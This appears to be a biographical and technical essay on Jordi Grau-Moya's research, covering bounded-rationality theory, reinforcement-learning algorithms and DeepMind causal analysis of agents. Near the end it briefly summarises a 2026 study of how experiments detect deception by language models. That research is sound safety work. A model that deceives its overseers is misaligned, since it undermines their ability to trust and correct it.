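# Jordi Grau-Moya: from bounded-rationality research in Tübingen to Google DeepMind

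## Education and doctoral research in Tübingen, 2011 to 2017

Jordi Grau-Moya is a machine-learning researcher from Terrassa, Spain, who works at Google DeepMind. He received an engineering degree from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia in 2011, with a thesis on spiking neural networks, models whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do. He did his doctorate in Tübingen, Germany, under Daniel Braun at the Max Planck Institutes for Intelligent Systems and for Biological Cybernetics. Near the end of it, he interned at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in Boston, working on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to collect reward. He submitted his thesis, *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty*, in October 2016 and passed the oral examination on 14 June 2017. The University of Tübingen lists the thesis's publication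 date as 5 July 2017. That year he joined the Cambridge company PROWLER.io, later Secondmind, to work on agents with tuneable behaviour, and in June 2020 he moved to DeepMind to work on AI safety.

Grau-Moya's doctoral thesis starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how desirable it is, and takes the action with the highest average utility. The agent's rule for choosing actions, which is often probabilistic, is called its policy. The standard theory assumes that the agent can evaluate every possible action and fully trust its own model of the world. The thesis drops both assumptions, since no real decision-maker meets them. An agent with limited time, information or computing power is boundedly rational, and one that doubts its model faces model uncertainty. Grau-Moya treats both with the same mathematics, which he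 adopted from Braun and Pedro Ortega.

### The price of deliberation

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derive a formula for the cost of changing one set of probabilities into another. They assume that the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that rarer events have higher costs. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost of an event with probability p is −(1/α) log p for some number α. They compare this to physics, where squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction of its box takes work proportional to the logarithm of that fraction.

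A decision then looks like this. The agent starts with a prior policy ρ, the default probabilities with which it would act if it did not think at all. Deliberation changes them into a new policy π. The average cost of the change is the relative entropy between the two, Σ π(x) log(π(x)/ρ(x)), which is zero when they are equal and grows as π moves away from ρ. The agent's best policy maximises

Σ π(x)U(x) − (1/α) × relative entropy of π from ρ

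and the solution is

π(x) = ρ(x) exp(αU(x)) / Σ ρ(x′) exp(αU(x′)).

The resource parameter α sets how far the agent can move from its default policy, called the prior. For example, an agent might choose between two actions with utilities 1 and 0, with a prior that picks each with equal probability. At α = 0 the agent doesn't deliberate, so it follows the prior and picks the better action half the time. It picks the better action with probability 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 5. The information needed to move from the prior rises from 0 bits at α = 0 to 0.16 bits at α = 1 and 0.94 bits at α = 5. Picking the better action every time would require exactly one bit. As α goes to infinity, the agent becomes the perfectly rational agent of the standard theory.

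In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), whose presentation Grau-Moya follows, Ortega, Braun and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it. An outside observer sees a trade-off between utility and cost in the result. They reject the alternative of letting the agent reason about its own costs of reasoning, because that reasoning has costs too, and so on without end.

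The weak point is the link between bits and actual computation, which Grau-Moya admits in the thesis "has to be studied case by case". The link works well, for example, when an agent draws candidate actions at random from its prior policy and accepts each with a probability that rises with its utility. In *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) use the fact that the average number of draws before acceptance is then at least the exponential of the relative entropy, so one bit means at least two draws and two bits at least four. The relative entropy therefore gives a lower bound on how much sampling this agent does, but an agent that searches a decision tree would need a separate argument.

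The same workshop paper examines how an agent can acquire its prior policy. The agent faces several environments and, after each accepted action, shifts its prior slightly towards that action. In a simulation with ten actions and five environments, the prior approached the best one possible, and the agent needed fewer and fewer draws. Agents with a low resource parameter developed priors concentrated on the few actions that did well on average across the environments, because they lacked the resources to work out the best action for each one. *Bounded rationality, abstraction and hierarchical decision-making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015), which Grau-Moya co-wrote, extends the idea by deriving abstractions and layered decision-making from the same resource limits.

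Time is harder to include, because the formula describes an agent that has finished adjusting to its utilities. In a chapter that was under review when he submitted the thesis, Grau-Moya treats an agent that must act before it has finished adjusting as a physical system out of equilibrium. The utility it loses by acting too soon corresponds to dissipation, the energy a physical process wastes when it runs too fast to be reversible.

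### Putting a number on distrust

The formula also works on beliefs. Let the agent have a model of how likely each outcome is, and let it deviate from that model at a price, again in relative entropy. An optimist deviates towards good outcomes and a pessimist towards bad ones. Either way the value of an option comes to

F = (1/β) log E[exp(βU)],

where E is the average under the original model and β sets the direction and size of the distortion. A fair bet that pays 1 or 0 is worth 0.50 as β approaches zero, which is its plain average. At β = −2 it is worth 0.28 and at β = 2 it is worth 0.72. The pessimist at β = −2 acts on a distorted belief in which the chance of winning is only 0.12; the price of distorting the belief that far makes up the rest of the 0.28. For small β, F is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so β measures risk-sensitivity, the weight an agent gives to the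 spread of outcomes as well as to their average. (The optimist maximises over beliefs and the pessimist minimises. Equation 1.10 of the thesis, the risk-averse case, has "max" where it needs "min", but the formula for F is correct.)

Economists call it risk when people don't know how a fair coin will land, and ambiguity when they don't know whether the coin is fair. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, people try to win a prize by drawing a ball of a given colour, either from a box with equal numbers of black and white balls or from one with unknown proportions. About 70 per cent choose the known box, and they stay with it when the prize moves to the other colour. No single belief about the unknown box can explain both choices.

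To model ambiguity, Grau-Moya applies the formula to the agent's belief about the probabilities themselves. A bet on a coin known to be fair is worth 0.50 at any β. If every possible bias of the coin seems equally likely, the bet is worth only 0.42 at β = −2, whichever side wins the prize. As the agent watches more tosses, its belief narrows and the effect of ambiguity fades.

### Testing the theory on arm movements

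Braun had already studied risk in movement. In *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2011), people chose between a movement of fixed effort and one whose effort varied. Such tasks did not require people to estimate anything they could not see. *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration* (Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun, 2012) added a hidden quantity for people to estimate.

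Six students from the University of Tübingen held a robotic handle and moved a cursor to a bar 25 cm away, trying to hit a target halfway there. The target's sideways position varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1 cm. In half of the trials they saw the target clearly. In a quarter they saw five dots scattered around it for 80 milliseconds, and in the remaining quarter they saw nothing and had to rely on where earlier targets had been. Beyond the halfway point the handle could resist the movement, by an amount that depended on where the subject had crossed. Each subject did 750 trials without resistance, then 750 with less resistance on the left, then 750 with less on the right.

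When subjects could not see the target, they moved on average 8.1 mm further left in the block that favoured the left, and 8.0 mm further right in the block that favoured the right, than in the trials without resistance. With the blurred view, the shifts were 2.2 and 3.2 mm. When subjects could see the target clearly, they stayed within a millimetre of its centre. Five of the six subjects showed this pattern.

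Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that this rules out a risk-neutral explanation, because a risk-neutral subject would also trade accuracy for ease, but by the same amount however uncertain the target was. That is true in their model, which penalizes a miss by the square of its distance. But subjects heard one beep for a hit and another for a miss. If a narrow miss is as bad as a wide one, a risk-neutral subject should also shift further toward the easier side under uncertainty, because the chance of a hit then changes little from one guess to the next and the difference in effort matters more. The data are good evidence that uncertainty and effort interact, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

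It is also unclear what was biased. Grau-Moya writes of biased beliefs in the thesis chapter, but he and his co-authors write of biased responses in the journal article. Subjects reported only by pointing. Grau-Moya and his co-authors add in the article that the bias might have shrunk if they had revealed the target's true position after each trial.

In the next experiment, the unknown was another player's intentions instead of a hidden target. In the stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both players, but either can catch a hare alone. In *The effect of model uncertainty on cooperation in sensorimotor interactions*, Grau-Moya, Hez and colleagues (2013) turned the payoffs into forces on the same kind of robotic handle. Players felt no resistance if both hunted stag. A player who hunted stag alone felt a strong force,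 and one who hunted hare always felt half that force.

The opponent was a computer player built on the theory. It counted the human's past choices to form a belief about the next one, distorted that belief according to β, and chose with a consistency set by α. Six people, again from the Tübingen student pool, played two sessions of 40 sets. Each set had 25 rounds and used a new β between −20 and 20. People cooperated more when the computer was more optimistic. This trend was clear when the computer's choices were consistent (p < 0.001) and weaker when they were erratic (p < 0.05).

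Most learners would adapt in that way, since an optimistic computer player hunts stag more often. A more telling comparison is with "fictitious play", the textbook model in which a player responds to the observed frequency of the other's choices. In that model, whether the record covers two rounds or ten should not matter if the opponent has hunted stag exactly half the time, because stag and hare then have the same expected payoff in this game. But after an even record over two rounds, three subjects leaned significantly towards stag and one towards hare, while after roughly even records over ten rounds nobody leaned either way. The theory predicts this, because a longer record leaves less room for distrust. The ten-round comparison was looser, though. Too few records were exactly even, so it includes anything from 40 to 60 per cent stag, and it covers only play against the erratic opponent.

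Grau-Moya concedes that a person with no distrust who arrived expecting partners to be friendly would behave in the same way. He replies that the computer players were evenly balanced between optimists and pessimists, so subjects had no statistical reason to expect friendliness. People may still bring that expectation with them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Each study had six subjects, so neither can show how common these attitudes are in the general population.

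A third study, published with Ortega and Braun in 2016, compared an Ellsberg-style choice between urns with a movement task involving the same kind of ambiguity. Subjects' attitude to ambiguity changed with how the options looked on the screen, but not with whether they had to make a skilled movement.

### Planning with both constraints

All three experiments involve single choices. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to sequences of choices. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of such problems, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on its current state and action. The paper's algorithm limits how much the agent deliberates and also protects it against errors in its model, whereas earlier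 planners did only one or the other.

It computes a value F(s) for every state s, in two steps. For each action a, and for each model of the world that the agent considers possible, let Q(s, a) be the average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Then

V(s, a) = (1/β) log E[exp(βQ(s, a))]

F(s) = (1/α) log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(αV(s, a)).

The first line averages over the possible models, adjusted for the agent's optimism or pessimism. The second combines the actions for an agent that can move only a limited distance from its prior policy. The values on the left also appear on the right, inside Q, so the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats the calculation for all states until they settle. The paper has a proof that they always settle on the same answer. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the simulations, the bound on the error shrinks by a tenth with every pass.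 With unlimited α, a β near zero gives ordinary Bayesian planning, and a β of minus infinity gives planning for the worst case.

The test was a small grid with a goal worth 1, holes that cost 1, and "chance tiles" that push the agent to a neighbouring tile with probabilities it does not know. Four settings produced four different routes:

| α | β | Route the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | Wide lower corridor, expecting luck on the chance tiles |
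| 3 | −400 | Wide upper corridor, away from the chance tiles |
| 11 | −400 | Narrow upper corridor, the shortest way without chance tiles |
| 11 | 400 | Narrow lower corridor, across two chance tiles |

An agent with low α acts partly at random, so it avoids narrow passages where a stray step is dangerous. The two parameters also have different effects when the agent can learn. A low α makes it explore more, but it keeps acting partly at random after it has learned the map, which can permanently lower its reward. A high β draws it towards unknown tiles until it has learned what they are. Before then, its optimism can make it stick with a bad plan for too long, and the agent with the lowest β did better early in the simulation.

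Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm requires a lot of computation because it has to integrate over all the models the agent considers possible. They suggest sampling as a way to make it practical. Finding an exact plan for an agent with little computing power takes more computation than finding an ordinary plan. Results on a toy grid are also limited evidence of how the algorithm would perform on problems of realistic size.

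### Who did what

According to the contribution list in the thesis, Grau-Moya contributed the idea, the main equations and the algorithm of the planning paper. Felix Leibfried analysed the convergence, and Tim Genewein ran the simulations with Grau-Moya. Grau-Moya and Braun designed the 2012 experiment and wrote the article, Grau-Moya collected and analysed the data, and Ortega contributed materials or analysis tools. Grau-Moya and Braun also came up with the idea for the stag hunt study. E. Hez took part in the experiments and analysis, and G. Pezzulo took part in the writing.

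In his acknowledgements, Grau-Moya thanks Braun for being a supportive supervisor and "Pedro", whom he calls a lifelong friend, for teaching and challenging him. He also lists "Tim" and "Felix" among his colleagues and friends. He gives no surnames for these three, but his co-authored papers suggest they are Pedro Ortega, Tim Genewein and Felix Leibfried. Leibfried finished his own Tübingen doctorate in 2017 on a related subject, *Decision-making with limited information-processing resources in single-agent and multi-agent systems*. Ortega and Genewein later worked with Grau-Moya again at DeepMind.

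## Industry research at PROWLER.io, 2017 to 2020

Vishal Chatrath, Dongho Kim and Aleksi Tukiainen founded PROWLER.io in Cambridge in 2016 to sell a platform for automated decisions. According to Bdaily's *PROWLER.io raises £10m for its new AI decision-making platform* (2017), the platform would cover the interactions of vehicles, robots, game characters and people. The first market was video games. According to Cambridge Wireless' *Company profile*, the company's agents would replace hand-written rules in games. On 29 September 2020 the company renamed itself Secondmind, presented itself as "the decisions company" and launched the Decision Engine, forecasting and planning software for businesses. Early users included the logistics company Kuehne+Nagel and the carmaker Mazda.

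Grau-Moya had left three months earlier. He worked as a Senior Machine Learning Researcher and describes his work as developing techniques for "tuneable behaviour of artificial agents". In Tübingen he had mostly used the bounded-rationality formula to describe how people act, but at PROWLER.io he used it to train agents, so an engineer could choose the resource parameter α. Felix Leibfried, his colleague from Tübingen, also joined the company and became his most frequent co-author there.

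### Correcting overestimates

Their first paper from the company applied the formula to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow a given action in a given state. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.

Early estimates contain errors, and the highest estimate is often the one with the largest upward error. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher estimate is +1 three times in four, so the agent expects 0.5 on average.

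In *An Information-Theoretic Optimality Principle for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Bou-Ammar replace the maximum with (1/α) log Σ ρ(a) exp(αQ(s, a)), which lies between the average under the prior policy ρ and the maximum. In the example, with a uniform prior and α = 1, the agent's estimate is 0.22 instead of 0.5. If α is too low, the estimates become pessimistic, and there is no formula for the ideal value. They therefore tie α to the inverse of the recent prediction error, which makes the penalty heavy early in training and lighter later. On Atari video games, a common benchmark, their agent scored higher and learned from less play than the deep Q-network (DQN), the best-known neural-network version of Q-learning.

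### Opponents of adjustable strength

People soon lose interest in a computer opponent that they can't beat. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, address this by giving each side of a game its own resource parameter. They presented the paper at IJCAI, a large AI conference. With α₁ for the player and α₂ for the opponent (the paper has β_pl and β_op), the value of a state is

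V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( R − (1/α₁) log(π₁/ρ₁) − (1/α₂) log(π₂/ρ₂) ) ],

where the sum runs over time steps t, γ is the discount factor, R is the player's reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior policies, both uniform. The player always tries to make V large. The opponent does the same if α₂ is positive, and tries to make V small if α₂ is negative. A negative α₂ also flips the sign of the last term, so that straying from the prior still counts against the opponent.

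Suppose the opponent can either block the player, who then gets 0, or step aside, which gives the player 1. The opponent steps aside with probability 0.12 when α₂ = −2, 0.50 when α₂ = 0 and 0.88 when α₂ = 2. It becomes a perfect adversary as α₂ goes to minus infinity and a perfect teammate as α₂ goes to plus infinity. The situation is worth the same to the player as the fair bet in the doctoral theory, with α₂ in place of β. The mathematics is the same as in the 2016 planning algorithm, with the opponent's choice in place of the unknown model of the world.

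Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the value is the same whichever side optimises first, but the formulas in their algorithm don't compute it exactly. The opponent's reply is calculated separately for each of the player's actions, as if the opponent could see the move before answering. In matching pennies, where the player gets 1 if two hidden coins match and 0 otherwise, both sides should choose at random, and the value is 0.50 against an adversary of any strength. With α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −2, the player's formula gives 0.28 and the opponent's gives 0.72. The algorithm therefore misjudges situations where both sides move at once, although changing the parameters still makes the agents stronger or weaker.

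A game that adapts to its opponent has to estimate α₂ from play. The player records the opponent's action in each state, calculates how probable those actions would be under its current estimate of α₂, and adjusts the estimate to make them more probable. It has to learn only one number, while other methods try to learn the opponent's whole policy. The player then sets its own parameter to α₁ = |α₂| + Δ, where Δ is the advantage it should have.

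The first tests used a five-by-six grid, in which the player lost 0.02 for every move and gained 1 for picking up an object. The two agents could block each other, and a perfect adversary could have kept the player from the object forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues fixed α₁ at 20 and varied α₂ from −20 to 20 in steps of 5. The player did well with helpers and weak adversaries but badly against strong ones. Its rewards were slightly lower when they repeated the test with α₁ = 5. The estimation method recovered hidden α₂ values of 5 and −10, each from three different starting guesses.

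They then moved on to the video game Pong, using a neural network to estimate a Q-value for each of the 81 combinations of the two sides' actions. A player with α₁ = 20 lost on balance to an opponent with α₂ = −50 and beat weaker ones. In the balancing test, a player with α₁ = 50 was much stronger than an opponent with α₂ = −20. When the player adjusted α₁ to match its running estimate of the opponent, the game became even, with an average score of about zero.

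All of these opponents were programs that followed the same formula, so the tests don't show whether the method would keep a human player interested. Against a person whose play doesn't fit the formula, the estimate would settle on the closest match. The paper guarantees that the average estimation error vanishes against a fixed opponent, but the bound can grow without limit if the opponent keeps changing, as a person who improves during play would. The paper leaves other prior policies and games with many agents to future work.

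### Learning the prior policy

A uniform prior penalises an agent for favouring any action over the others. This encourages exploration but is a disadvantage when some actions are rarely useful. In a corridor with the goal at the right-hand end, for example, the prior penalises the agent whenever it favours going right.

In 2019, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Peter Vrancx, another colleague at PROWLER.io, presented *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their method let the agent learn its prior along with its policy. The idea goes back to Grau-Moya's doctorate, which included simulations of agents that learned a prior in simple one-step choices.

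Learning the prior changes what the penalty measures. Let p(s) be how often the agent is in state s, and p(a) = Σ p(s)π(a|s) how often it takes action a overall. Writing D for relative entropy, the average penalty splits into two parts:

Σ p(s) D(π(·|s) ‖ ρ) = I(S; A) + D(p(a) ‖ ρ).

I(S; A) is the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. The second part is never negative and is zero when the prior ρ equals p(a). The best prior is therefore the agent's own overall frequency of actions, and with that prior only the mutual information remains.

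Suppose an agent faces two equally likely states and can go left or right in each. If it goes left in one state and right in the other, the best prior gives each action a probability of one half, and the penalty is one bit. If it goes right in both, the best prior always picks right, and the penalty is zero. Under a fixed uniform prior, the penalty would be one bit in either case. With a learned prior, the agent incurs a penalty only for letting its action depend on the state.

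The algorithm, called MIRL, improves the policy and the prior together. In the Atari version it repeats these steps:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest ρ(a) exp(αQ(s, a)), or else explores by drawing an action from the prior. The probability of exploring falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps.
2. It stores the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′ in a memory.
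3. It moves the prior slightly towards its current policy: ρ ← (1 − η)ρ + ηπ(·|s), where η is a small number.
4. At every fourth step it trains its network on a sample from the memory, so that Q(s, a) moves towards r + (γ/α) log Σ ρ(a′) exp(αQ(s′, a′)).
5. After each round of training it moves α towards the inverse of the network's error.

In a corridor of 3 by 20 cells, MIRL learned to move right sooner than ordinary Q-learning and soft Q-learning, which uses a fixed uniform prior. In an 8 by 8 grid where the agent had to go left exactly once, MIRL did about as well as the other two.

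The main test compared MIRL with DQN and soft Q-learning on 19 Atari games. Like MIRL, soft Q-learning adjusted α during training, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what a learned prior adds. After 50 million steps, MIRL's median score was about 30 per cent above soft Q-learning's and 50 per cent above DQN's. It reached soft Q-learning's final level in about half as many steps, and DQN's in about a fifth as many. The table shows each method's best result during training, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that this measure is not very robust.

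| | DQN | Soft Q-learning | MIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it was best | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Mean score | 356 | 389 | 413 |
| Median score | 167 | 231 | 330 |
| Up N Down | 183 | 231 | 394 |
| Seaquest | 22 | 36 | 65 |
| Alien | 102 | 51 | 40 |

Most of MIRL's gain came from using the learned prior in the Q-values rather than from exploring with better-chosen actions. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this by giving soft Q-learning the same way of exploring in eight of the games, where it improved slightly but stayed well behind MIRL. They did not compare MIRL with Rainbow, which they named as the strongest method of the time, but they suggested combining the two.

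They also noted that MIRL could fail when an action is essential once but heavily penalized everywhere else. The prior may give that action so little probability that the agent never tries it when it matters. Mixing in some uniform exploration might help. They had no proof that learning the policy and prior together converges, though they expected one to be possible for small problems.

In *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) prove convergence for a single round of updates, holding future state values and state frequencies fixed. They explain that a more general proof is hard because the best prior depends on what the agent does in every state, so the usual method of updating each state independently doesn't apply.

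In the same paper, Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the method to continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, with an algorithm called MIRACLE. They compared it in the physics simulator MuJoCo with soft actor-critic, a leading method that in effect has a uniform prior, and kept everything else in the two programs the same. MIRACLE was consistently better on the simpler tasks and sometimes better on the harder ones, most clearly with the four-legged "Ant". They noted that it favours actions close to those the agent has taken before, which may not be the best ones.

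### Empowerment and the Bellman toolbox

Mutual information can also serve as a reward. An agent's empowerment in a state is the largest mutual information it can achieve between its actions and the states that follow. An agent with two actions has one bit of empowerment if they lead reliably to different states, and none if they lead to the same state. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, add empowerment to the ordinary reward, in the hope of guiding an agent towards states with many options while its policy is still poor. They presented the paper at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. They prove that the combined problem has a unique set of values and that their procedure converges to them, a guarantee that was missing for the learned prior. In MuJoCo they tested one algorithm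 that learns reward and empowerment together and another that adds empowerment as a bonus to soft actor-critic. Both learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, the joint algorithm sped up early learning with the simulated robot Ant, and the bonus helped with Hopper and Humanoid. Neither was consistently better than plain soft actor-critic. Leibfried and his colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two goals, which can arise because a task may reward states with few options.

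Grau-Moya also co-authored *Bellman* (McLeod, Stojić and colleagues, 2021), a software toolbox released in March 2021, nine months after he had moved to DeepMind. It provides tools for model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. McLeod and colleagues argue that industry needs such methods because companies often have no simulator to train agents in, and an agent that learns by trial and error alone performs badly early on, which is costly in a live production system. Users can swap one model or planning method for another and compare the results under the same conditions. The toolbox didn't include Grau-Moya's own algorithms at its release, but McLeod and colleagues mention MIRACLE as a possible addition. The author list gives Grau-Moya's affiliation as Secondmind and Vrancx's as IMEC, a research centre in Louvain, Belgium,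 with a note that Vrancx did the work while at Secondmind.

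## Causal safety research at DeepMind with Ortega, Genewein and Delétang

After moving to DeepMind in June 2020, Grau-Moya co-wrote two reports on causality, which list him in a team called AGI Safety Analysis in March 2021 and Safety Analysis that October. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.) The team was led by Pedro Ortega, his friend from Tübingen, who worked at DeepMind from 2016 to 2022, according to his *CV and Bio*. Tim Genewein, also from the Tübingen group, was probably there before Grau-Moya too, since the bibliography dblp lists a joint paper with Ortega from 2019. Grégoire Delétang was publishing with the team by October 2020, but it is unclear whether he arrived before Grau-Moya. That month the team released a paper on algorithms for causal reasoning, with Genewein as first author, and one on meta-learning, with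 Delétang as second author. In meta-learning, developers train a system on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights.

Both 2021 reports rely on the difference between observing a variable and setting it. People who carry umbrellas often have wet shoes because rain is a confounder, a common cause that makes the two vary together. Handing out umbrellas on a dry day makes nobody's shoes wet. Setting a variable from outside like this is a causal intervention, written do(x). P(wet shoes | umbrella) is therefore high, but P(wet shoes | do(umbrella)) is no higher than the overall probability of wet shoes.

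### Experiments on trained agents

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that observation alone cannot show why an agent acts as it does, so analysts have to experiment on it. Delétang, Grau-Moya and Miljan Martic share first authorship. The team writes that it had often misread agents' behaviour because it lacked a rigorous method, and it wants AI systems to be tested as strictly as new medical treatments.

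The analyst puts a trained agent into a simulated environment and studies its behavior without looking inside its neural network. Agent and environment both make random choices, but the simulator derives all of them from one random seed, so runs with the same seed always go the same way. The analyst can rewind a run, change one thing, such as the position of an object, and let the run continue from there. The analyst then picks a few variables that matter to the question, writes down which could affect which, and estimates the probabilities from many runs. With this causal model, the analyst can calculate how likely one event is after seeing another, how likely it is after bringing the other about, and what would have happened in a past run under different conditions.

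One experiment uses a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. In the test mazes, sand always goes with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right. Delétang and colleagues trained agent A only on those two combinations and agent B on all four. Both agents collect the pill almost every time, so an observer can't tell them apart. The team then randomized the pill's position independently of the floor and, in a further test, randomized the floor independently of the pill. The table shows how often each agent took the left or right exit when the pill was on that side or the floor was the type paired with that side, estimated from 1,000 runs.

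| | Agent A: left, right | Agent B: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the pill, merely observed | 0.996, 0.987 | 0.996, 0.996 |
| Follows the pill, analyst places the pill | 0.536, 0.473 | 0.996, 0.996 |
| Follows the floor, analyst sets the floor | 0.996, 0.987 | 0.515, 0.497 |

Agent A had learned to follow the floor. Once the pill moves independently, it finds the pill about half the time, as it would by chance. Agent B goes to the pill on either floor. (The report pairs sand with the left exit in its description and grass with the left exit in its results, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

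The calculation behind the first two rows is

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) P(floor | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) P(floor),

where both sums run over the two floors. In the first line, a pill on the left means sand, so only sand counts. In the second, each floor keeps its overall frequency, so the sum includes grass floors with the pill on the left. That combination never occurs in the test mazes unless the analyst creates it, and it is where agent A goes wrong. If all four combinations had occurred by themselves, an observer who recorded the floor could have told the agents apart with the same formula and without intervening. The analyst has to intervene when two possible causes always occur together, or when nobody has thought to record one of them.

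In the other five use cases, the team examines whether an agent relies on internal memory, whether it copes with rewards in new places, what it would have done in a different setting, which of two agents is copying the other, and which chain of causes leads to an agent's decision. In the memory test, an agent without internal memory solved a task that seemed to require it by keeping to one side of a wide corridor, so it did not need to remember a cue from the start. When the team pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell from about 0.98 to 0.11 in one direction and to less than 0.01 in the other.

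All six environments are small grid worlds, and in several of them the team had built in the flaw it later found. Delétang and colleagues concede that finding the right hypotheses takes ingenuity and a lot of labour, and that they don't know how to automate it. The confounder in the maze is the floor, which anyone can see, but confounders will not always be so visible. The team gives no confidence intervals and warns that estimates from too few runs could make failures look rarer than they are. They suggest that the method would work on language models such as GPT-3, but they didn't try it.

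*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the same kind of causal model to a language-model agent. The model's variables are the user's prompt, the agent's action, the feedback from the environment and the agent's final report. The aim is to estimate what the report would have been if the user had worded the prompt differently. The model separates the random part of each word choice from the rest, so an analyst can change the prompt while keeping the randomness fixed, much as one can by reusing the seed in the DeepMind simulator.

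*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can learn about an agent's future choices from its past behaviour. It assumes that the agent chooses the best action according to an internal model of the world. In one example, the agent picks between two treatments, which help 40 and 60 per cent of patients. An observer then tries to predict its choice for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models fit all the existing data. Under one, the treatments would help 20 and 80 per cent of the new patients, and under the other 80 and 40 per cent, so the observer can't predict the choice. In other cases past behaviour can still rule out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when. Ruling out a choice is easier if the new conditions were already common in training.

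*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examines experiments on deception by language models. None of the designs it tests can show whether a deceptive goal arose in the model itself or came from outside. Similarly, interventions in the maze show that agent A follows the floor, but only its training history explains how it came to do so.

### Self-delusion

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model does with words. Developers can train one on records of an expert at work, then have it do whatever it predicts the expert would do next. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that this can go wrong when the expert knew something missing from the records. The report has 19 authors, five of them from the Safety Analysis team, including Grau-Moya, Genewein and Delétang. It builds on work Ortega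 and Braun published in 2010.

The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, and a the number of the box that someone opens. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. The model learns from many records of this, but the records don't include θ.

As a spectator, the model does well. It sees the expert open box 1 and correctly predicts a prize, since

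P(prize | a = 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 at random, adds the choice to the sequence and applies the same formula. Again it predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have done the same for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, because the model takes an action that it generated itself as evidence about the world. The confounder is θ, which determines both the expert's choice and what is in the box. The model's own choice did not depend on θ, so it counts as an intervention, and θ keeps its original probabilities:

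P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

One has to know the causal order to use this formula. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the choice would be evidence, and the prediction of 1 would be correct.

Over many rounds the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If a model treats its own pulls like the expert's, each pull of a lever multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other lever, by 6. If the lever doesn't pay, the model divides those odds by only 3, so they still double overall. When the model treats its pulls as interventions, the factor of 6 disappears and only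 the payouts change the odds.

They show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on the best lever in one run and on a wrong one in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same bad lever 19 times, although that lever paid out only five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best lever in all three runs. Three runs per method prove very little, so the case for interventions rests on the mathematics. If the two methods were equally good, four successes in six runs would split three to one in favor of interventions by chance one time in five.

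In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are interventions. Ortega and colleagues say the error is negligible when observations reveal the hidden facts. For example, a model that can see into the boxes has nothing to infer from its own choice. They expect the error to matter when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more information, but they didn't measure how often this happens in real language models.

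### Counterfactual teaching

To prevent self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose a form of meta-learning in which an expert takes part. In each training task the expert knows the hidden facts and the model does not. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to each action the expert might take next.
2. It draws an action of its own from these probabilities and carries it out.
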